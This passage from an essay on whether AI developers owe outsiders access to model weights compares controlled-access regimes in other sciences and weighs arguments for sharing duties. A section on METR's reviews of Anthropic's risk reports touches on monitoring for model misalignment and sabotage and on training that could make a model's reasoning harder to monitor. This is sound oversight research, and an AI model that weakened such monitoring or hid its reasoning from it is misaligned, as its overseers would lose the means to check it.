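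Kembery and Reed complained in 2024 that companies decided who got access to their models, and what kind, in an ad hoc and opaque way. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a grid of access types and user groups (governments, auditors, researchers, the public) and commit in advance to when it would grant or revoke each type of access for each group. A rejected researcher could then point to a rule, but the company would still write and apply that rule.

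### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had more private access to Anthropic than most outsiders. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report.

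Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Private access therefore changed the reviewers' judgement, and readers learned something they could not have learned from the public report. But readers cannot see the examples, so they cannot check whether the examples support that judgement. Another expert might have found them less worrying, or more so. Publishing the weights would have let outsiders test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, but it would not have solved this problem, because a company's monitoring is not part of its model.

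The review was also not fully independent, because its terms gave Anthropic the right to redact it or block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change while Anthropic looked over the text. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and expected later work to have different terms.

METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper, using extensive private data to estimate how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival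 developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers lose more by relying on a summary, even a competent one, than they would if the evidence pointed clearly one way.

A smaller discrepancy did become public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, thought this was more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible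 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Private reviews can also improve the work under review. When METR examined an earlier Anthropic report, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Testing downloaded weights would not have revealed these miscommunications.

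Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify such an auditor, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, which weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

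The criticism in METR's reviews is some evidence of its independence, though readers can judge only the criticisms that were published. A better test would be for a second evaluator, with no ties to METR, to study the same private material and reach its own conclusion. Scientists would recognise that as an independent check. Anthropic could keep the material unpublished, but it would have to give another evaluator access or let another body choose who gets it.

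### How the schemes compare

The table applies the six conditions to the main arrangements. For METR, it covers the deeper access of late 2026.

| Arrangement | Provably the same model | Lasting | Deep enough | Developer cannot refuse | Free to publish | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access to a closed model | No | No | For prompting | No, but it rarely screens customers | Usually | Usually |
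| The same, with FlashProve | Yes, if the prototype is sound | No | For prompting | No | Usually | For a single study |
| Claude Opus 3 on request | No | As long as Anthropic allows | For prompting | No | Usually | Usually |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Not to readers | As long as Anthropic allows | Yes, and beyond the model itself | No | Conclusions yes, much of the evidence no | For a funded evaluator |
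| AlphaFold 3 weights for academics | Yes, by comparing files | Yes, for those who have a copy | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |
| NDIF, for open-weight models | Yes, against one's own copy | Yes, since others can host the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the weights are public | Yes | For small models, or by renting |

Every arrangement for closed models fails at least the fourth of the six conditions. Premise 3 therefore fairly describes the choices researchers had in 2026, even though it is false as a general claim. NDIF comes closest to fully replacing running one's own copy, but only because the developers of its models have already released the weights.

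A developer that wanted to meet the conditions without a public release could deposit a copy of each model with a university or public institute outside its control. The institute would decide whom to admit, run their experiments on a server like NDIF's, limit how much data each experiment returned, and attach proofs of which weights had produced the data. Secure data centres in other fields work in a similar way, and nearly all the technical parts exist, at least as prototypes. The developer would have to trust the institute to protect the weights from theft, and would no longer decide who may check its claims. A company may have honest reasons to refuse because of the risk of theft, but refusing because it wants to choose who checks its claims is much harder to reconcile with wanting its results believed.

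## How other sciences share dangerous or sensitive materials

In several sciences, a body other than the authors already decides who may see the material behind a published result. Economists publish findings from tax records, geneticists from patients' DNA and virologists from viruses that could start an epidemic, and none of them can post everything online. They rely on controlled access, sharing only with approved people under set conditions. Cases where controlled access keeps results checkable are evidence against premise 3, that only a download gives lasting and independent access, and cases where it has failed to are evidence for the premise.

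### Confidential official statistics

Statistical offices promise people and businesses that their answers will stay confidential, so researchers cannot take the individual records home. They work in a secure research data centre, or log in to one remotely, and leave with only the results that staff have approved. Many centres organise their rules around the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues developed at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s:

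- Safe projects: the proposed use is lawful and worthwhile.
- Safe people: the researchers have had training and can be trusted to follow the rules.
- Safe settings: the computers and rooms prevent unauthorised copying.
- Safe data: the records carry no more identifying detail than the project needs.
- Safe outputs: the results reveal nothing about any one person.

Staff check outputs because harmless-looking results can reveal private information about a person. Suppose one table shows that a firm's 11 employees earn £30,000 on average, and another shows that the ten other than the director earn £28,000 on average. The totals are £330,000 and £280,000, so the director earns £50,000.

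A sceptic can apply to the same centre and rerun the authors' code on the same records. In France, journals and authors can also ask cascad, a certification agency with its own access to the national secure data centre, to rerun the code there and certify whether the results match. This gives readers an independent check of the calculation without showing them the data.

### Genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run a database of genetic studies, dbGaP, since 2007. Anyone can read the descriptions of the studies. To get individual participants' data, a researcher and their institution apply jointly, and a committee of NIH staff decides whether the proposed use fits what the participants consented to. Approved researchers can download a copy. The researchers who ran the original study have no say in the decision, so a critic does not need their permission.

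NIH has changed what it shares as it has learned more about the risks. In 2008 geneticists showed that summary statistics, which had been public, could reveal whether a particular person was in a study. NIH put the statistics behind the same controls as the individual data, then reopened most of them in 2018 after concluding that the risk was small.

From 2012, UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, let approved researchers download data stripped of names and addresses, on condition that they deleted their copies when the project ended. In mid-2024 it began to require nearly all of them to work on its own cloud platform instead. It said that the data had become very large and that it wanted more control than it could have over copies on other people's computers. Researchers who could not do their work on the platform could ask its Access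 Committee for an exemption. The Transmitter's *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists* reported that the charity would decide these requests case by case, and that nobody knew how readily it would grant them.

### How UK Biobank's data got out

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings, all linked to projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. In two of the cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account, according to an Oversight Committee report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the researchers and institutions responsible.

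The platform was supposed to prevent this, but researchers could download their results, and nobody checked whether the files also contained participants' records. In the terms of the Five Safes, UK Biobank had approved the projects and the people and built a secure setting, but it did not check the outputs. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough. The privacy campaign group medConfidential says in its *Reply to SMC exchange* (2026) that it knows of hundreds of earlier leaks, including student work posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that the data remain online.

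An output check might well have stopped the April export. A table with 100 measurements for each of 500,000 participants holds 50 million numbers, while the results of an ordinary analysis might hold a few thousand. UK Biobank has since decided to check all results before they leave the platform. Staff will do this by hand at first, and an automated system is due in early 2027.

### Delay and unequal admission

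UK Biobank also closed the platform to every researcher worldwide, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a phased reopening from September (Collins, 2026, in *UKB-RAP*), but on 14 September a user was still asking when work could resume. On 22 October Collins said that an outside security firm had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for the government and the health bodies that supply its data, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet Caixin. In December the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about a staged reopening.

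All existing projects got six extra months, but UK Biobank stopped taking new applications and aimed to resume in late 2026. Someone without a project who began to doubt a UK Biobank paper in May could hardly have started checking it that year. The 2024 rules had let existing projects keep working on data they had already downloaded, so a laboratory with its own copy did not depend on the platform. Advocates of downloadable weights claim the same advantage. But UK Biobank now wants to move those projects onto the platform too, because it cannot see what happens to the copies.

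Some researchers wait longer than others for access, and some never get it. UK Biobank will readmit only people whose institutions have met all their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects, so one researcher may have to wait for a colleague to comply. Since April 2025, NIH has refused controlled data to institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, regardless of the individual applicant's merits. In the United States, research that uses confidential Census Bureau data must benefit the bureau's own programmes, so a sceptic who only wants to check a paper may have to explain how the check would help the bureau.

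Researchers pay for computing on UK Biobank's platform, although the charity offers credits to those who need support. They would also have to pay for computing at a secure facility for AI models, where rerunning a large model could cost far more than a statistical analysis.

### Dangerous viruses

Virologists usually publish their methods but restrict access to the virus. The US government keeps a list of the most dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, called select agents. An American laboratory that holds any of them must register, accept inspections, obtain security clearance for its staff, and get approval before sending a sample to another registered laboratory. As a result, only registered laboratories can repeat the published experiments. This arrangement depends on the methods being safe to publish, which two papers on bird flu put in doubt in 2011.

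The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made mutated H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Public-health officials badly wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals, and the results suggested that it could, but the papers also described some of the mutations that let the viruses spread.

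NIH had funded both studies, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts. On 20 December 2011, NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions without the details that could let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* reproduced the full recommendation, which was to omit experimental details and mutation data "that would enable replication". The board was asking the journals to remove the information that reproducibility norms require authors to provide.

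The advice was not binding, but the government agreed with it and both journals held the papers back. The government also said it was working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. In January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, according to NIH (2012). The pause lasted about a year.

In February, the World Health Organization convened a panel of experts, who heard unpublished data and clarifications from the authors. MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* reports that the panel did not back the plan to publish only redacted versions. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

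NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the mutated virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that monitoring of wild strains was too slow to benefit much from it. All 18 members had read the same manuscripts and heard the same presentations, so their disagreement came from judgement rather than unequal access to information.

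A letter from board member Michael Osterholm to an NIH official soon made the dissent public. The US health secretary still accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and the Dutch government granted Fouchier the export licence it required for sending the paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June in a free-to-read special issue. Fouchier's paper had only just appeared when the blog emptywheel declared the board's fears entirely unfounded, and publication did not show whether anyone would misuse it.

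The board's standard supports unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to create a significant, near-term danger to public health and safety, or unless the risks are too great for any benefit to justify. This is a version of premise 5 with an exception, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something. But the board had no good way to apply the exception, because without a controlled way to share sensitive details, they could only go to everyone or to almost no one. In March the board was still calling for such a system, three months after the government had said it was working on one.

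### Controls on biological AI

Some developers of biological AI have tried to avoid that choice by releasing a model's weights but leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation, released the weights, code and data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model predicts those viruses' sequences poorly.

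Filtering the training data does not reduce reproducibility, because the published results come from the filtered model and anyone can rerun it. However, anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Later in 2025, researchers recovered part of the missing ability by fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The filter's protection therefore depends on controlling access to the removed data, and many virus sequences are already public.

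A proposal published in *Science* in early 2026 would control the data instead. Its Biosecurity Data Levels are modelled on laboratory safety levels. Almost all biological data would stay open, and the strictest rules would apply to a narrow class of new data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Developers could then publish the weights of most biological models, but a model trained on the restricted data would need its own controls.

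Another case comes closer to what NSABB wanted in 2012. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders missed some of them. The team helped to fix the software before publishing, and kept the riskiest data and code out of the paper. A separate non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds this material and reviews requests from researchers. A sceptic can therefore get what they need to check the results without Microsoft's permission if the non-profit approves.

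### A weakness in cryptography that few people can check

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a result that is much harder for outsiders to check. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are hurrying to switch to those standards.

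Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

This is better evidence than the companies' word alone, since a government agency with the relevant expertise has vouched for the result. But Whitehouse did not say publicly how the agency had checked it, and the agency may have relied on American work. The agency is also part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence service, which has its own interest in weaknesses that few people know about. Readers can reasonably believe the weaknesses exist but cannot judge how serious they are or how much of the work the models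 did.

Anthropic handled an earlier set of results differently and could explain them openly because they affected no system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only makes an attack faster, which is harder to confirm, even with a machine-checked proof.

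In principle, a company can demonstrate a practical attack on a signature scheme without revealing how it works:

1. A sceptic creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the company the public one.
2. The sceptic chooses a message and asks the company to sign it.
3. The company returns a signature, and the sceptic tests it with the public key.

If the scheme were secure, nobody without the private key could produce a valid signature, so producing one is evidence of a flaw. But this demonstration also reveals which scheme is weak, and it works only if the attack is practical to carry out. A developer can offer similar evidence about a closed model by using it to answer new test questions that a sceptic has written.

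### How far the analogy with weights holds

| Material | What the public gets | What stays restricted | Who decides on access | How outsiders check results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | Results, and often the code | Individual records | The statistical office | Rerun the code in a secure centre |
| dbGaP | Study descriptions and most summary results | Individual genetic and health data | NIH committees | Use a copy for an approved project |
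| UK Biobank | Published results | Participants' records | UK Biobank | Work on its platform, when it is open |
| Dangerous viruses | Methods, with rare exceptions | Samples | Government regulators | Repeat the experiment in a registered laboratory |
| The 2026 cryptographic weaknesses | That they exist | The algorithms and methods | The companies, in consultation with the US government | They cannot, apart from government agencies |
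| A closed model | Papers and hosted access | Weights | The developer | Query the model while it is available |

The precedents resemble model weights in two ways. Release can harm people who had no part in the research, such as patients or the victims of a cyberattack. The same material is also useful to both honest and dishonest users, so someone has to tell them apart. Anyone who accepts controlled access to viruses has to accept that openness in science has exceptions, and premise 5 cannot hold for every conceivable model.

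The comparison with viruses fails because weights can be copied with almost no effort. Storing a virus sample and growing more requires a laboratory, which inspectors can visit. Solaiman and colleagues share Amodei's concern that developers can hardly monitor copies of weights. Health data are a closer match. UK Biobank can demand that researchers delete their copies and audit whether they did, but it cannot recall a file that has reached the open internet. Critics of release are right that a mistaken release of weights cannot be undone, and geneticists have long had to manage the same problem.

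Weights may even be easier to guard inside a secure facility. At four bytes per number, the table of 50 million measurements would take up 200 megabytes. The weights of a very large model can take up 1,000 gigabytes, 5,000 times as much, so a thief would find it harder to pass them off as results. The UK Biobank breach is a reason to check everything that leaves such a facility, but it is only weak evidence that a facility for models could not work.

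Commercial interest makes a bigger difference. An AI developer can lose customers when a critic overturns its claims, whereas a statistical office loses little when a critic overturns an economist's paper that used its data. The developer also profits from keeping its weights away from competitors. When it refuses access, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reason is danger or commercial interest. The reasons may also be mixed, as with AlphaFold 3.

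Other fields reduce this problem by taking the decision about access away from the person whose claim is in question. No independent body makes that decision for closed general-purpose models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and it planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may be a sensible precaution against misuse, but because OpenAI itself controls access, a sceptic has nobody else to appeal to.

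A developer who cites virus laboratories or health data to justify withholding weights is therefore relying on only half of the precedent. Those fields restrict the material, but they also let qualified critics request access from someone other than the author. The developer can fairly reply that each additional holder of the weights could leak them, and UK Biobank's experience gives that reply some support. But the objection is weaker if an outside body only chooses who may run experiments on the developer's own computers, because the weights would stay there.

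## Whether commercial developers are bound by scientific sharing norms

The sharing rules of journals and conferences apply to authors, so premise 4, which extends the duty to companies that build models, needs a separate argument. Advocates can base that argument on a company's participation in science, its public claims, its debt to open research, or other people's dependence on its models.

### Participation in science

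Anyone who submits a paper to a journal or conference agrees to its rules. Google, OpenAI and other developers have gained credit and recruits by publishing at scientific venues, so they owe what those venues' rules require. This basis for the obligation is the easiest to accept because the companies chose to publish.

It also requires the least, because the duty covers only the papers a company submits and goes no further than the venue's rules. NeurIPS, for example, accepts "the code is proprietary" as an answer. Advocates can reply that joining a community means accepting its customs as well as its written rules, but customs vary between fields. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that criticised a paper from LHCb, a physics experiment at CERN, for not publishing everything needed to repeat its analysis. The criticism was reasonable by general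 open-science standards, but LHCb normally keeps such files inside the collaboration, and specialists do not consider this a fault. AI companies could likewise argue that withholding weights is now normal in their field.

Commercial developers did much to make it normal not to share. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among notable models in the top quarter for computing power, academic laboratories built around 65 percent in the early 2010s but about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of industry researchers built around 81 percent in 2022. Custom is a poor guide to companies' obligations if those that dominate a field can relax its customs by ignoring them.

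### Claims made to the public

Suppose a company announces that its model answers 90 percent of a set of medical questions correctly. The argument from claims has three premises:

1. Whoever asks the public to believe a result owes people the means of checking it.
2. Developers ask the public to believe the scores they announce.
3. Checking a model's score requires access to the model.

This reason applies wherever the company makes the claim, including on its own website. Critics of health start-ups have made a similar argument. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, led a study of highly valued health companies that had published little influential research. According to the study, as quoted in Healthcare Dive, confidential data sharing with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community". Ioannidis told MedCity News that companies can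 have legitimate reasons for publishing little.

The best objection to holding companies to scientific sharing norms is that a product announcement is not a scientific paper. A carmaker that advertises low fuel consumption does not owe anyone the engine's design. But people can buy the car, measure how much fuel it uses, and keep it after the maker stops selling it. The equivalent for a model would be lasting access to the version the company tested, along with the test questions and scoring method. The objection therefore defeats a duty to publish weights, but companies could still have a duty to make their reported scores checkable.

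A company could also meet the duty by claiming less. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the strength of a claim to the evidence its authors will share. A claim would count as fully supported if the evidence was public, and as supported with qualifications if only a confidential panel had examined it. If nobody outside the company could see the evidence, the claim could appear in a paper only as background. The proposal was designed for safety claims, but it would work equally well for medical ones. The company could keep its weights and its test private if it stopped presenting the 90 percent as an established result.

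### Reciprocity

Developers build language models on work that other people shared. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, in 2017. Developers also use free programming tools such as Python and PyTorch, and train their models on text that millions of people wrote. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative practice owe a fair share of its burdens. On this view, a company that draws on open research but shares none of its own work is a free rider.

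AI companies went looking for the research, so Robert Nozick's objection that people cannot create a debt by giving someone a benefit they never asked for has little force here. A better objection is that the people who shared their work did not ask for this kind of repayment. Scientists who publish a method expect citations, and many free-software licences explicitly let companies use the code without giving anything back.

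Reciprocity also does not specify what companies should give, so it is a reason to contribute something to open science but not specifically the weights behind a published result. Google gave away BERT as well as the transformer, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that by 2021 about 3 percent of NeurIPS papers studied BERT or its close relatives. Meta created PyTorch. Both companies could say they have given a good deal in return. The people who wrote the training text would gain little from a release that mainly helped researchers.

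### Dependence

The argument from dependence is that people who know others rely on something only they themselves can maintain should take reasonable care not to leave those others without it. Developers know that scientists rely on their models, which Dunivin found in many thousands of papers. Scientists also can't easily build replacements. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022. Industry laboratories built 16 of them without outside partners, and academic institutions built one that way.

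*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that an agent built on an undisclosed model inherits that model's opacity. Nobody can fully audit the agent's discoveries without knowing what data the underlying model was trained on and how its developer tested it.

Companies can answer that scientists chose to depend on their models, often when an open-weight model would have done the job. A novelist who writes every book in one word processor does not oblige its maker to keep selling it. This argument is weaker when the company encouraged the reliance, as OpenAI did by offering Codex as a free beta, or when the model itself is the object of study.

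Even where this argument holds, it mainly supports a duty to maintain a service. An electricity company has to keep the power on and warn customers before cutting it off, but it does not have to give them the power station. A developer could meet a comparable duty by providing stable model snapshots, long notice before retiring a model, and some access afterwards. Releasing a retired model's weights becomes the obvious remedy only if the developer will not take these steps.

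### Trade secrets, investors and promises

Anyone who obtained a leading model's weights could sell the same service without paying to train the model. Releasing weights would therefore cost a company far more than releasing a script, and the law allows companies to protect valuable secrets. But a legal right to secrecy does not entitle a company to scientific credit for claims that depend on what it withholds. The commercial case for secrecy is also weaker for old models, which are worth less to competitors, although their weights might reveal methods the company still uses.

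Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because of concerns about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. A company can reasonably remove a training method from an evaluator's report, but if it can also remove an unfavourable score, the evaluator is no longer an independent check.

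Duties to investors leave companies room to share their research. Directors have wide discretion over how to serve a company's interests, and Meta and Alibaba have released weights while answering to shareholders. Besiroglu and colleagues list commercial reasons to publish research, including recruitment, reputation and stopping competitors from patenting an idea. If a company does have an obligation to scientists, its promises to investors do not remove it.

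Most developers never promised to share their models. OpenAI is a harder case. Elon Musk, one of its founders, has described choosing the name because the laboratory was supposed to be transparent and publish all its research, as Kahn (2023) recounts in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*. But in its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Given its founders' statements, critics can fairly complain that OpenAI changed direction, but those statements were hardly a binding promise to release every future model.

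### Company reports that look like papers

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a 98-page document that looked much like a scientific paper, with an abstract, tables of test scores and references. OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training methods, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Kahn that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable.

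Whether sharing norms apply to a document should depend on its purpose. If they covered only peer-reviewed papers, a company could avoid them by posting its research on its own website and still collect citations. Extending them to every statement about a product would require methods sections in advertisements. The GPT-4 Technical Report's tables reported experiments and presented the scores as evidence for researchers, as a paper does, so the argument from claims applies to them but not to a price list.

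System cards are documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Companies publish them partly to follow their own safety policies, but they also present experimental results for readers to believe, as papers do. A company can fairly reply that readers know journals do not review system cards. But the lack of review makes independent checking more valuable, since perhaps nobody outside the company checked the results before publication.

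OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a company blog post that makes a research claim and includes an appendix on methods. It reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said it published the post partly because the public needs to understand such systems. The post also reports how much code OpenAI's researchers write and how many experiments they run. Releasing model weights would not help anyone check those figures, because they come from the company's internal records.

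Developers rarely report enough for others to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiled public test results and compared 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, developers' reports filled in 0.0 percent of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, such as the settings used, while outsiders' reports filled in 16.6 percent. Some fields may be blank because part of the database comes from automated copies of leaderboards. The outsiders' low figure suggests that poor reporting is not only a commercial problem.

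### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data and computing power to their models' effects on society. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, and the other ten companies averaged about 30. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

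The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added new companies. Much of the 2024 increase had also come from a new procedure in which companies submitted their own reports. Some companies did change a great deal, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives Meta's score as 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, while Amazon's fell by only two points.

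Releasing weights does not make a company open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, had an average score of 30, compared with about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. Many of the indicators, such as energy use, have little to do with reproducibility, so the scores do not show whose results are easier to check.

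Companies were less willing than universities to share code even before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. Teams of academics released their code 81 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 49 percent for teams entirely from industry. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of what it publishes, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (as cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules include a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper now. DeepMind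 responded that the rules tell researchers early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year (as summarised in joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*).

A six-month embargo delays checking, but selective publication can do more lasting harm. Researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If a company runs ten comparisons and publishes only the six its model wins, readers with the weights could confirm all six and still get the wrong impression.

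Ai2 releases far more of its Olmo models, including the weights and training data. Outside researchers have used both to study demographic bias in clinical uses and to test whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs match the information they rely on. Another team searched the training data to study how models reason about drug names. Olmo shows that full release is feasible and useful to science, but because Ai2 does not aim to make a profit, it doesn't show that a company could afford to do the same.

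DeepSeek is a closer comparison because it is a company. It published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed paper about the model appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek added details about training and safety in response to the reviewers' questions. It did not publish the full training data, so outsiders could rerun R1 but not rebuild it. The release shows that commercial secrecy does not always rule out sharing weights, although a company trying to catch up may gain more from the attention than the leader would.

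### Who can enforce the norm

Conferences and journals can reject a company's paper, but the company can still publish the same claims on its website. This limits the proposal from Vishwarupe and colleagues that NeurIPS reject papers whose main safety claim rests on evidence that nobody outside the company can examine, even in confidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes compliance with reporting standards as voluntary, uneven and largely unaudited, so the rules may not work well even for accepted papers.

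Funders can make sharing a condition of a grant, but this affects only companies that want the money. Funders have more influence over the alternatives to company models. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public computing resources for academic research, and note that a French public organisation supported the project that built BLOOM. Publicly supported models like this reduce dependence on companies without requiring any company to release anything.

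Readers can give less weight to claims they cannot check, but customers may have more influence than scientists over what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to businesses, including IBM, about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may ask harder questions before buying, but with only four companies in the group, the difference could have other causes.

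None of these groups can compel a company to publish its weights, but governments could do so by law. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Under the proposal, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that researcher can run. This goes much further than scientific norms and is meant to let countries agree on which research is too dangerous. It would rest on an agreement between governments, so a company could not avoid it by publishing less.

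### Whether strict rules would reduce publication

A company can respond to a strict sharing rule by not publishing. Suppose a conference that would otherwise receive 100 company papers about closed models starts to require weights. If companies submit ten papers with weights and withhold the other 90, researchers gain ten models they can keep but lose 90 peer-reviewed papers. The companies might post some of the 90 on their websites, probably with less detail. Companies would give up less under a rule that required five years of hosted access, so more of them might comply.

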